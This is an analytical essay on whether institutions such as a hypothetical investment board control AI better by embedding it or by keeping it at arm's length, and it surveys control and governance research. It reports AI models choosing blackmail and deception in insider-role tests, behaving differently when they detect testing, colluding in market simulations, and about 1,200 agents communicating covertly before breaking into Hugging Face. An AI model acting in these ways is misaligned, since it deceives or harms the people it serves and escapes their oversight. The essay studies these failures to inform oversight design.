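# Bringing AI inside institutions or keeping it at arm's length as a way to control it

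## What does it mean to bring an AI inside an institution or keep it at arm's length?

Boards, cabinets, regulatory agencies and military staffs make decisions that bind other people, and many now use artificial intelligence (AI) in making them. Company boards are the easiest to observe. Directors use AI systems to summarise long papers and rehearse awkward discussions, and a few boards have given an AI system a place at their meetings. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 directors and senior executives in which 49% of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions should stay with humans. The survey comes from Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, so the figure may be too high.

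An institution has to decide where to place its AI as well as what the AI may do. A decision body is a group with authority to make binding choices, such as a board, an agency panel, or a commander with a staff. Embedding an AI means giving it a standing role in that body's work, with regular access to its information and a regular part in its deliberations. Keeping an AI at arm's length means using it only from outside the body, on set questions and with limited access, while humans make the decision separately.

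An invented case makes the options easier to compare. A public investment board of nine people runs a national savings fund created by parliament. A minister appoints the members, who decide by majority vote what to buy, how much risk to take, and how to vote the fund's shares in companies, some of which build AI. A permanent staff writes their papers. A supplier has offered the board a capable AI that can process everything the staff produces and analyse it faster than the staff can. All nine members want to use it and must choose an arrangement for doing so.

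### The range of arrangements

The options run roughly in order of how large a part the AI has in the decision:

1. A tool that one member uses. She uploads the papers the night before and asks for the weak points. The other eight may not know.
2. An outside adviser on set questions. The board sends a written question, such as what a 30% fall in chip stocks would do to the fund, along with the data needed to answer it. It gets a written answer and then decides on its own.
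3. A standing observer. The AI receives the papers for every meeting and a live transcript, and members can ask for its comments.
4. A participant with a voice. The AI can raise a point in the discussion without anyone asking.
5. A voting member. The AI's vote counts like anyone else's.
6. A delegate that decides alone. The board hands over a class of decisions, say the daily rebalancing of the portfolio, and reads reports afterwards.

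Most present use is near the top of this list. Lloyds Banking Group, the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 index to acknowledge using an AI agent in its board's work, reportedly uses it to plan agendas and prepare analysis before meetings. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) describes two cases further down the list: a virtual adviser that a real-estate institute in New South Wales appointed to its board in 2024, and an AI called Aiden Insight that an Abu Dhabi holding company made a non-voting board observer the same year. AI voting members are rare, though Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has one. According to Bana and Julka, most jurisdictions require a company director to be a natural person, which rules out AI voting members for most companies. The head of Board Intelligence, who has a commercial interest in boards using AI, told Birchall that an AI might one day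 interrupt a meeting to disagree, but that giving it a legal vote would be "a dangerous leap".

An outside adviser is clearly at arm's length, and the roles from standing observer to voting member are embedded. The two ends of the list are harder to classify. A private tool is formally outside the board, but if all nine members consult the same one before every meeting, the board has something close to an embedded AI without having chosen to embed it. A delegate that decides alone takes no part in deliberation, because the board doesn't deliberate on the decisions it delegates.

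Ordered scales of this kind are old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for operating undersea vehicles remotely. More recently, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions) by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. These names can mislead because they describe the human's role: an agent whose user is only an observer does everything itself, while an AI that only observes a board does very little.

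Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. Likewise, the quality of the supplier's AI does not determine where the fund's board should put it.

### Access, say and ease of removal

At least three things vary separately: what information the AI gets, how much say it has in the decision, and how easily the board can remove it. A single ordered list wrongly suggests that these change together as the AI moves down it.

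Other writers have found the same problem with single scales. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and few powers, while an agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has low autonomy and many powers. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes each agent along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats each right that an organisation grants an agent, such as access to data or permission to act, as separately adjustable.

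A human board observer can have wide access to a company's information without any say in its decisions. Venture capital investors often negotiate for one. Zeberkiewicz's *Considerations in Drafting Board Observer Arrangements* explains that an observer may be entitled to attend every meeting and receive every paper the directors receive. The observer should have no vote or veto, and does not count towards the quorum. The board can exclude the observer from parts of a meeting, for instance to protect legally privileged advice. Almost all of this rests on contract, because the law gives observers hardly any rights. The fund's rebalancing delegate would be the opposite case, with full say over daily trades but access to little beyond prices and the target portfolio.

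Having a say also involves more than voting. Kellblog's *The Proper Role of the Board Observer* describes an observer who talks and questions managers as freely as the directors do. It concludes that the investor effectively has two seats, since the vote itself takes about a minute. An AI's influence can be less visible. If the nine members read the AI's summary instead of a 300-page paper, the summary determines what they know when they vote. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues more generally that a person can stay responsible for the final decision while the system shifts their attention and confidence, and therefore their judgement. Economists distinguish between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the outcome.

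How much say an AI has in an institution is separate from how easily it can be removed. In a sample contract clause, Law Insider's *Key Holder Board Observer*, only the investor can remove the observer at will, and the board can do so only for cause, such as wilful misconduct. That observer has little formal say but is hard for the board to remove. Conversely, a board could give an AI a vote for a six-month trial and end the trial by simple majority.

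Dependence is a bigger obstacle to removing an AI than the contract. An institution depends on an AI when it can no longer do its work acceptably without it. If the fund can cancel its subscription on a day's notice but the analysts who used to write the risk papers left two years ago, the right to cancel is of little use. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, recommend that an organisation which replaces employees with AIs should be able to promote, demote or fire the AIs, and should keep a fallback plan for doing the work without them.

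Depending on an AI often also means depending on its supplier. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) describes regulated organisations that are accountable for the results of AI they buy, for example in credit scoring or fraud detection, but have little insight into the underlying models. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) suggests that when an organisation has no control even over how it uses a supplier's model, limiting dependence may do more good than refining internal review.

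### Who works for whom, and who answers

Much of the argument about AI in institutions draws on the economics of delegation, in which a principal hands a task to an agent, who carries it out and usually knows more about it. (The AI agents above are "agents" in a different sense, though an AI agent can be both.) *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies Jensen and Meckling's classic 1976 account of delegation to AI. When the two parties differ in interests or information, delegation has three costs: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the residual loss, which is the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from what the principal would have chosen. If the fund lets the AI trade without prior approval, the board saves on monitoring but risks a larger residual loss.

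That loss often comes from a preference gap, the difference between what the agent would choose and what the principal would choose with the same information. An AI trained to raise measured returns may favour more risk than the fund's savers would accept, even if the AI and the savers agree on every fact.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that the usual legal and economic remedies for such problems may not work on AI. Incentive pay is the clearest example, since a bonus does not motivate a trading model.

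In the fund, the AI would be an agent of the board, as the staff are, and the board is an agent of Parliament and the savers. Bana and Julka note that a company board gets almost all its information from the managers it is supposed to oversee. An AI could reduce that reliance by letting directors check the managers' account independently, but the directors would also have to check the AI's work.

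Two further terms describe what the nine would want from any agent. The first, steerability, is how readily the people in charge can change what an AI does and have the change hold. Machine-learning researchers use the word more narrowly. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) defines it as reliably meeting a wide range of specific user goals. The paper distinguishes two kinds of error, miscalibration, where the output moves too much or too little in the requested direction, and side effects, where something else changes as well. It found side effects even in strong language models. Both errors would matter to the fund. If the board asked an AI to be more cautious about debt, it might overshoot and reject every bond, or it might become pessimistic about shares too. The board also needs the correction to last into next month's meeting and through the supplier's next update,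 which the narrower measure doesn't cover.

The standard account of accountability, Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the fund, the board is the actor and a parliamentary committee might be the forum. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) argues that AI today too often fails to meet these conditions, because people cannot question it, discuss its actions with it or sanction it. Language models have made questioning and discussion easier, though a fluent answer may not be a true account of how the system reached its output. Sanctions remain difficult because an AI may not care about them, whereas a board member will care if the committee asks the minister to dismiss them.

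### Two claims about control

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and then reliably achieve them, leaving out goals that would come about anyway. Setting the goals matters as much as achieving them. If the nine choose a target return and a limit on risk, and the fund reliably meets both, they control it. If the fund meets both but the nine can no longer revise the target without the AI's proposal in front of them, they have lost some control.

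On this account, control depends on who has it and at what level. The board can lose control of individual trades but keep control of policy. If only the chair understands the AI, the chair may gain control at the expense of the other eight members. The same AI can therefore have different roles in different decisions. Chin and colleagues suggest roughly this, with AI helping to set operational goals that people can check quickly. On strategic goals, they suggest it should only advise and leave the proposals to the group.

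In a more common but narrower usage, control means control of the AI itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) says that loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control of things they care about, such as a food supply, through disruption alone, even if no AI gains control of anything. They also think people might keep control of those things without directly controlling the AI.

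This difference separates two claims that people often treat as one when they argue for embedding. The first is that embedding makes the AI itself easier to control, because the nine work with it every month and can notice its mistakes and correct it. The second is that embedding helps the institution control AI elsewhere in the world. The fund owns shares in AI companies and votes on how those companies behave, and an embedded AI might help it see sooner what they are doing and vote more shrewdly.

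Either claim could be true without the other. The nine might have an AI that follows every correction and still have no influence over the companies. Or they might catch a company hiding a dangerous product by using an AI they can barely steer. The evidence for the two claims also differs. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that courts and Congress could ask AI systems about an agency's decisions and so get cheap expertise for checking the agency. That gives some support to the idea that AI makes institutions better overseers, but the proposal is about using AI to oversee agencies in general. A court could also put such questions to an AI kept at arm's length. The claim about the wider world therefore needs a reason why *embedding* AI helps, beyond the reasons for using it at all.

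Some people hold that an AI inside the decision body is easier to correct and direct than one outside it. They often add that an institution that works this closely with AI will be better at governing AI elsewhere. Others hold that embedding an AI makes the institution dependent on it and hides who is responsible for decisions, and that keeping it at a distance leaves the choice with people. For the fund, the question is whether the AI should get the papers and join the discussion, or only answer a written question without attending the meeting.

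## Why might an AI inside the institution be easier to steer?

People who favour embedding AI in institutions give four main reasons. Context and regular correction should keep an AI closer to the institution's purposes. People learn a system's faults by working with it. Adopting AI early and gradually should be safer than adopting it in a crisis. And institutions have long got unreliable members to behave reliably, so they may be able to do the same with AI.

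The arguments about learning and timing are about people, so they would hold even if nothing the board did changed the AI. They support only a claim about the institution's own capacity. The argument about unreliable members depends on a much stronger assumption, that an AI responds to rules and penalties roughly as people do. The argument from context doesn't require the AI to respond to penalties, but it does require the AI to use what it learns in the way the board hopes.

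### Context and correction

An AI inside an institution may be easier to steer because it can learn purposes that people leave out of their requests. Suppose the investment board asks an outside AI how to raise the fund's return, and it recommends selling a stake in a regional water company. Its figures are right, but it doesn't know that the board bought the stake because a parliamentary committee asked it to. Nobody mentioned this because everyone in the room already knew. An AI that had read three years of the board's minutes would have known too.

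*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) summarises Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's view that no contract covers every situation, and neither does an objective that developers train into a model. Among people, courts and social norms fill the gaps. An embedded AI would have the board's precedents, past arguments and reactions to earlier proposals to help fill them. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) gives the example of an AI that buys supplies for a firm. The firm tells it to get a good deal, but it also tries to be helpful to the supplier's AI. Nobody has attached a score to either aim, so how it balances them depends on its instructions and training. Staff who saw its first few deals could tell it if it was giving too much away.

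The argument assumes that some of the institution's purposes are unwritten, that its papers and discussions reveal enough of them, and that an AI with that material will use it to serve those purposes. Hardly anyone would dispute the first assumption. Whether the second holds varies from board to board, since many minutes record what the members decided but not why. The third is the most doubtful.

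An AI can understand an institution very well and use that understanding against it. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, cite simulations in which researchers placed leading models in insider roles. The models often chose deception, coercion or blackmail when these looked useful for a goal, even while acknowledging that they were breaking policy. Those were 2025 models in scenarios that testers had built to provoke misconduct, so the results don't show how often a current model would do this. They do show that a model given an institution's context may still act against the institution's purpose. Access to a board's private correspondence also gives an AI material for blackmail that it would otherwise lack.

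An AI can also learn the wrong lesson from correction. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment with the video game CoinRun, in which researchers trained an AI on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The AI still got past the obstacles, but it ran to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. Likewise, after two years of monthly corrections in a rising market, the fund's AI might have learned something that merely coincided with prudence. The nine members may also disagree, and Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, argues that training on the judgements of people with conflicting preferences yields a compromise that may satisfy none of them. And a correction made in a meeting is usually stored in the AI's notes or instructions and does not change the underlying model, so whether it lasts depends on how the supplier handles those notes.

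A board could get much of the benefit without embedding the AI, by attaching the minutes to its written question. An embedded AI would also have access to material that nobody thought to send. How much that matters depends on how often the board's questions leave out something important. The board could test this by sending the same question with and without the extra papers.

### Learning the system's faults

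If an AI worked inside the institution, the nine members would see its forecasts every month and could compare them with events. They might then learn where it goes wrong, just as a chair who has worked with the same finance director for five years knows which of his forecasts to discount.

Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) makes a version of this argument for governments. Agencies that start early have time to build expertise among their own staff and to test systems repeatedly. A government without experienced staff can't easily compare products or oversee its suppliers, and is easier for private companies to influence. This benefit comes from what people learn, so it would be just as large if the AI were a fixed piece of software that nobody could correct. That experience also helps with AI elsewhere, because members who have watched an AI fail will ask better questions of the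 AI companies whose shares they own. A board may also value the AI as a source of information that doesn't come from management.

But people learn a colleague's faults only if the results come back quickly, the colleague stays the same person, and the faults show up often. All three conditions are hard for an investment board to meet with an AI. It takes years to find out that a forecast about a thirty-year bond was wrong. The supplier may replace the model between meetings. The most damaging faults may be rare, and one board sees only one run of events. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran many simulations of the same AI agents under identical rules and found such large differences between runs that they warn against drawing conclusions from a single one.

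Daily work has one advantage over formal testing because it shows people how the system behaves in ordinary use. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, cite evidence that models can behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them.

The more serious worry is that familiarity makes people trust a system without making them any better at judging it. Forethought concedes that steady adoption could dull officials' sense of the risks, or make them want more automation than the government can safely handle. The argument from familiarity also supports regular use by people who check the answers more than it supports embedding. A staff analyst who sends the AI twenty written questions a day learns its faults too, probably faster than nine members who meet once a month.

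### Early adoption or a rush

Forethought, a research organisation, wrote in its essay that the US federal government was falling behind private companies in using AI. In early 2025, private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense held 70–90% of federal AI contracts, which left civilian agencies with very little. The causes were long-standing: few technical staff, slow purchasing, outdated computers, and officials who risk a lot and gain little by trying something new. Forethought expected the gap to grow, because companies that use AI well earn money and gain experience that make it easier to use more. And if AI progress accelerates, an agency that stays two years behind falls further behind in ability each year.

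The essay gives three reasons for governments to adopt AI sooner:

- **Capacity.** AI may cause problems too fast and too technical for a government working at its present speed. Officials may need AI tools to test models, stop cyberattacks or supervise AI agents, and agencies need years to train staff and update their systems.
- **Relevance.** Groups that use AI well will gain money and influence. If elected institutions can't keep up, power moves to companies, or to whichever part of the government adopted AI first.
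- **Avoiding a rush.** Pressure to automate keeps building while an agency waits. Then a crisis comes, and the agency installs in months what it should have tested for years.

Avoiding a rush is the reason most relevant to control. An agency that adopts AI gradually can build its own tools, add safeguards, test and revise, and spend its early savings on managing later systems. Forethought adds that agencies that wait will face worse conditions. There may be fewer suppliers, which would leave the government with less bargaining power. The systems will be more capable and act more independently, so installing them without thorough testing will be more dangerous. Mistakes may also do more harm in a less stable world.

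Forethought qualifies its support for speed. It warns that whoever controls a government's AI systems could use them to subvert democratic decisions, perhaps by making the systems' behaviour very hard to change later. Growing reliance on AI may weaken the government's oversight of AI companies. Agencies may use unreliable systems where failure would be catastrophic, as when a military system escalates a conflict. Other countries may see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. Forethought thinks care can reduce these risks but can't remove them.

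One critic found it plausible that gradual adoption is safer but objected that the essay gives no evidence for this. The critic also asked why a conspicuous failure would make an agency rush to install more AI. The essay's author clarified that they meant the government's own failures, such as a foreign hack that exposed its weak systems or an attack that an agency was too slow to stop. On the missing evidence, the author said only that this was one of the points they were more confident about and that they would welcome more analysis.

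I think the critic is right about the evidence.

The claim is not based on any comparison of early and late adopters. It assumes that a late adopter will rush, that an early adopter will take care, and that lessons from today's systems will carry over to much more capable ones. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. Forethought's fallback plans, meant for use if governments stay slow, also weaken the case a little. They include standby teams of experts who could join an agency at short notice, tools that officials could install quickly, and backup systems with staff able to take over. An institution that prepared all this could keep AI at arm's length and still avoid much of the rush.

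The critic also objects that officials who depend on AI may regulate it less, because restricting it would hurt their own work. On this view, governments already know enough to write decent rules and mainly lack the will. The author replied that governments need both knowledge and will, and that companies will have even more influence over a government that has no expertise of its own or relies on a single supplier. Both effects could easily be real, in which case adopting AI would make a government more able to regulate it but less willing to do so.

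### Britain's AI Taskforce

Britain has chosen to adopt AI early, under central direction. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government announced an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the Taskforce directs and carries out the government's AI strategy and leads the adoption of AI across the public sector. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the Prime Minister. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it and attends cabinet. In August the government named a director general, Ollie Ilott, to lead the Taskforce's work, as Civil Service World reported in *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

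The Taskforce is a unit of people who know about AI, and it gives no AI system a part in cabinet discussions. When Narayan said that AI "is now at the UK Cabinet's table", this meant Narayan's own place there. Burnham has since told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, a position the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain is therefore an example of a government building its own capacity, much as Forethought recommends, and offers no evidence yet on whether an embedded AI is easier to correct.

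Under the design, responsibility for the AI Security Institute, the government's existing body for AI security, moves into the same office that has the job of spreading AI through public services. The institute's experts will be closer to decision-makers, which should help when they have a warning to give, but officials responsible for spreading AI may not welcome it. Forethought suggests separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it.

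### Reliable conduct from unreliable members

Banks count the tills, require two signatures for large payments and dismiss people who steal, so they don't have to rely on every cashier being honest. Pierucci and colleagues want to treat AI agents the same way. Developers can't be sure what goals a model has learned, so the institution around it should make good conduct the best option whatever those goals are.

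The central device is a governance graph, a public map of the standings an AI can have and the ways it can move between them. In one version the standings are Active, Warning, Fined and Suspended. The AI's standing determines which actions remain open to it. Each move has a trigger, a waiting period before it can happen again, and a direction, either towards tighter restrictions or back towards normal work. A machine-readable rulebook called the manifest sets these rules out in advance. A program called the Oracle compares the AI's logged actions with the manifest. If the Oracle finds a breach, another program, the Controller, imposes the penalty.

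The manifest might require the fund's trading AI to keep every holding below 5% of the portfolio, or else be moved to Warning. If a holding reached 6%, the Oracle would open a case and the Controller would move the AI to Warning, where it needs a human's approval for large trades. After thirty days without a violation, it would return to Active. The "or else" matters to Pierucci and colleagues because an instruction with no consequence attached depends on the AI's disposition to follow it.

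The mathematics is simple. If an AI would gain $u$ from an action, a penalty $S$ reduces the gain to $u - S$. When $S$ is larger than the most the AI could gain by breaking the rule, breaking it no longer pays. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues allow for breaches that nobody detects. If the probability of detection is $p$ and the gain from a breach is $\Delta\pi$, the penalty deters when

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi.$$

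A breach worth 10 that the Oracle catches one time in four therefore needs a penalty of at least 40.

Pierucci and colleagues also claim that their approach scales better. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and any pair might behave badly together, but designers need to check the graph only once. A board with a single AI gains little from this.

### Whether penalties work on an AI

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the governance graph in a simulated market. Two AI-run firms, instructed to maximise profit, chose each round how much to produce of two goods. Without rules, the firms often avoided competition by each specialising in a different good. The researchers ran each condition 90 times. Severe collusion appeared in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with written instructions forbidding it, and 5.6% under the governance graph. The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion, and firms run by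 one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more with it than without it.

That is a large effect, and it appeared in all six combinations of models. But the firms still broke the rules often enough that the Controller issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. The firms also received a notice each round with their status and advice on recovering it, so clearer guidance may explain part of the improvement. Most importantly, the researchers had told these agents to pursue profit, which a fine reduces, whereas the fund's AI has no account to fine.

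Hyland-Wood and colleagues got a very different result in a simulated town where AI agents could steal, assault each other and burn buildings. They used only Grok models, as a worst case. When software blocked crimes before they took effect, no crimes occurred, and it stopped 341 attempts in 18 runs. When the town punished crimes afterwards, the punished agents carried on as before. In one set of runs, the median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time, but a single agent, whose prompt had steered it towards crime, received 54 of the 57 penalties. Other agents committed somewhat less crime when victims could prove their reports. The researchers designed the blocking system themselves, though they registered their plans in advance and published their data.

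The results of the two experiments can be reconciled. A fine worked on agents whose assigned goal was money, while punishment failed on an agent whose prompt pushed it towards crime. A penalty seems to work only if it threatens something the agent is already pursuing. Pierucci and colleagues accept that AI may lack the moral commitments, emotions and concern for reputation that restrain people when formal penalties don't, and conclude that control must rely entirely on formal penalties. But those penalties also depend on the agent's motives, except for the parts of the graph that simply remove abilities, such as suspension.

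Experiments with public goods games give another reason for doubt. In these games each player decides how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone, and people contribute more when they can punish those who hold back. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that people's contributions fell over the rounds of such a game while those of AI agents stayed flat or rose, apparently because the agents didn't revise their view of the other players. An agent that adjusts so little to what happens in a game may not adjust to a penalty either, though the models were small and fairly old. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose between a group with penalties and a group without, and found that models trained to reason at length became free-riders. Rules still matter a great deal, and *Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that agents behaved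 very differently under different market rules in a small experiment with four families of models. *In Search of Machine Normativity* accepts that AI agents can sustain norms in such games but notes that researchers know very little about what is at stake for them outside the laboratory, where there are no points to earn.

Relying on the institution also means relying on whoever runs it. In another study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the organisation that kept the central record cheated, letting through 71 crimes by its own agents and upholding all 55 of its accusations against innocent agents. If the AI's supplier also ran the fund's Oracle and kept its log, the nine would be in a similar position.

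Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that principles from human institutions should be tested on AI rather than assumed to work. He draws seven from social science. Members who use shared resources should contribute to them, and those in authority should be open to challenge. Conflicting jobs should be separate, judgements should be independent, and criticism should lead to correction. Humans should set the purposes, and the rules themselves should change with experience. His experiments would give matched groups of AI research agents the same models, tasks and resources, and vary only the rules. For example, agents in one group might have to review others' papers before publishing their own, while those in another could choose whether to review. Some reviewers would judge alone and others after discussion.

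Törnberg would measure what the groups achieve separately from whether they keep to the goals humans set, because a rule could improve one and damage the other. Agents can organise themselves around a purpose that nobody gave them. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which should have been working in isolation, found a way to communicate, divided up their tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

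Törnberg has built a journal for AI researchers, MoltJournal, that puts five of the principles into practice and logs every decision publicly. But his proposal concerns groups of AI agents, and the fund would have one AI among nine people. A closer test would be to give the same AI to several similar boards. Some would let it read the papers and join the discussion, and others would only send it written questions. Each board would correct the same mistake, and researchers would check at later meetings whether the correction had lasted.

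## Why might distance keep people in control?

People who want to keep AI at arm's length have two worries. An AI that can act may act on goals that nobody intended, so it seems safer to let it only answer questions. And an institution that no longer needs people's work may stop serving people, even if its AI follows every instruction. Making AI more obedient would ease the worry about goals but worsen the worry about institutions, because an obedient AI can replace more people.

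### AIs that only answer questions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an Oracle AI, which does nothing except answer questions. They saw no strong reason why AI should stop at human ability, and a system far beyond that level could steer the future according to flawed goals. Restricting it to answering questions removes most of its means of doing so. The investment board's written question about chip stocks is a small-scale example of this arrangement. The three researchers still found considerable difficulties in controlling an Oracle AI.

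An oracle may still have goals. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a "tool" that would have none. Gwern Branwen quotes the proposal in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues against it. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver free to change the settings or ignore it. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but the agent then carries out the action, while the tool only displays the calculation and the alternatives. Nothing instructs the tool to increase the quantity, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick its user. The fund's tool would rank portfolios by expected return and leave the buying to the staff.

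Branwen's essay lists several ways an AI could still steer people through its answers. Bostrom has suggested that an oracle might lead its users towards easy, useless questions. Armstrong has pointed out that a summary may leave out the drawback people would care about most, or present it as favourably as possible. Users also check the answers less as they come to trust them. And answers can change the world they describe, as when thousands of drivers follow the same directions and cause a jam. If the fund asked whether a company's shares would fall, heard that they would, and sold its large stake, the forecast would come true partly because the board believed it.

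These examples refute the claim that an AI is safe merely because it can't act, but not the weaker claim that people can examine its influence more easily when it answers in writing. The nine members can write down their own views before they open the answer, and put the same question to another supplier's AI. If an AI speaks throughout a meeting, the transcript will show what it said but not what the members would have concluded without it.

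### An adviser with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on what actions a system can take, how strongly it pursues goals and how intelligent it is. Confining an AI restricts its actions, but it can still act through the people who talk to it. Bengio and colleagues would rather remove the goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" has one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, and both account for uncertainty. They want to use it to help scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and make research on more advanced AI safer.

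A newer version of the design comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given the evidence:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P(y \mid x, D).$$

Here $y$ might be "this company will default within five years", $x$ is the situation described in the question, and $D$ is the evidence developers used for training. $Q$ is the system's answer, and $P$ is the probability an ideal reasoner would reach from the same evidence and starting assumptions.

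Two features of the training should keep the system from acquiring goals. First, the developers label most text as a record that somebody said something, and present only things like direct measurements and proofs as fact. If a finance director's memo calls a loan safe, the system learns that the director wrote this, and has to work out separately whether the loan is safe. This should make it less likely to pick up the motives of the people who wrote the text. Second, the training never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody acts on it, so the system has no incentive to influence the result. Most current models, by contrast, are trained partly on ratings of their answers, which rewards them for pleasing the raters.

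A guardrail then compares the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm) with and without each answer, and blocks the answer if it would raise the log-odds by more than a set threshold. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.70, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block it.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors do this, and nothing in the training favours them. The proof doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes. The design is promising, but nobody has yet shown how to perform its central step, labelling, at scale. The paper gives requirements for that step but no algorithm.

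It also supports distance less than it first appears to. The safety would come from how developers trained the AI, and if the method worked, the board could reasonably give the system access to every paper and meeting. How people used its answers would still matter. Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking what to do to reach some goal, doing it, and reporting what happened. A board that asked every morning what to buy, and always bought it, would have built an agent that acted through the board's nine members. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the predictor as one part of a larger system, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

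### Institutions that need people

Governments, economies and cultures mostly give people roughly what they want, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that nothing guarantees this. People secure some of what they want through deliberate choices, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The paper argues that they get more of it because institutions need them. Companies pay wages because they need workers, who then spend the money on things they like. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This need is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

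AI could remove institutions' dependence on people. If AI did most of the work, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Elections would continue, but politicians might ask AI for advice on which laws to pass and even on what the existing law is. AI would also make institutions better at whatever they already reward, including things that hurt people.

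Each loss would make the others harder to reverse. A company that had replaced its workers could spend its profits lobbying against limits on AI. If the state taxed those profits to pay everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently, and in the worst case might not survive.

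The historical support for this is suggestive. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive as they came to rely on their citizens for money and soldiers. They also point to states that live on oil revenue, where citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them. But Norway still needs its people to staff its ministries and police, while the argument is about a state that wouldn't need them for that work.

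That need also works as a check inside a single institution. Suppose the minister wants the fund to buy shares in a friend's company. At present, someone on the staff has to write the paper justifying the purchase, and that person may refuse or go to a journalist. An AI that writes whatever the board's chair requests removes that obstacle. Kulveit and colleagues say governments will want AI partly because a system under their control doesn't build its own power base or challenge orders out of conviction. This complicates the case for embedding, which counts steerability as a benefit, because a highly steerable AI gives more power to whoever steers it, and that may not be the public.

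The argument doesn't depend on whether the AI is inside the institution, though. The fund could dismiss all its analysts and still only send the AI written questions, or it could give the AI a seat and keep every analyst. *Gradual Disempowerment* most directly supports keeping people whose work the institution needs. Distance helps with this only because a separate human decision requires people able to make one. Kulveit and colleagues don't rely on distance alone, and their proposals include AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with faster competitors.

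Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, have something to replace the AI with, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how all three would fail.

### Dependence that feeds itself

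Keeping AI at a distance might keep people in control because each step towards dependence on it makes the next step sensible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes how people could lose control gradually, without any AI seizing it. AI begins with emails and paperwork, then runs projects and whole departments. Once it sets the pace of work, people need more AI to keep up. They gradually lose the skills to take over again, and switching the AI off becomes as disruptive as switching off a power grid. For the fund, this could start with the companies it owns. If they use AI to produce reports ten times as long, the board will need AI to read them.

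In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues call it increasingly essential for military strength to adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate AI into command. They evidently think a country can't escape the danger by keeping AI out of its military, because an army without AI would lose to one that had it.

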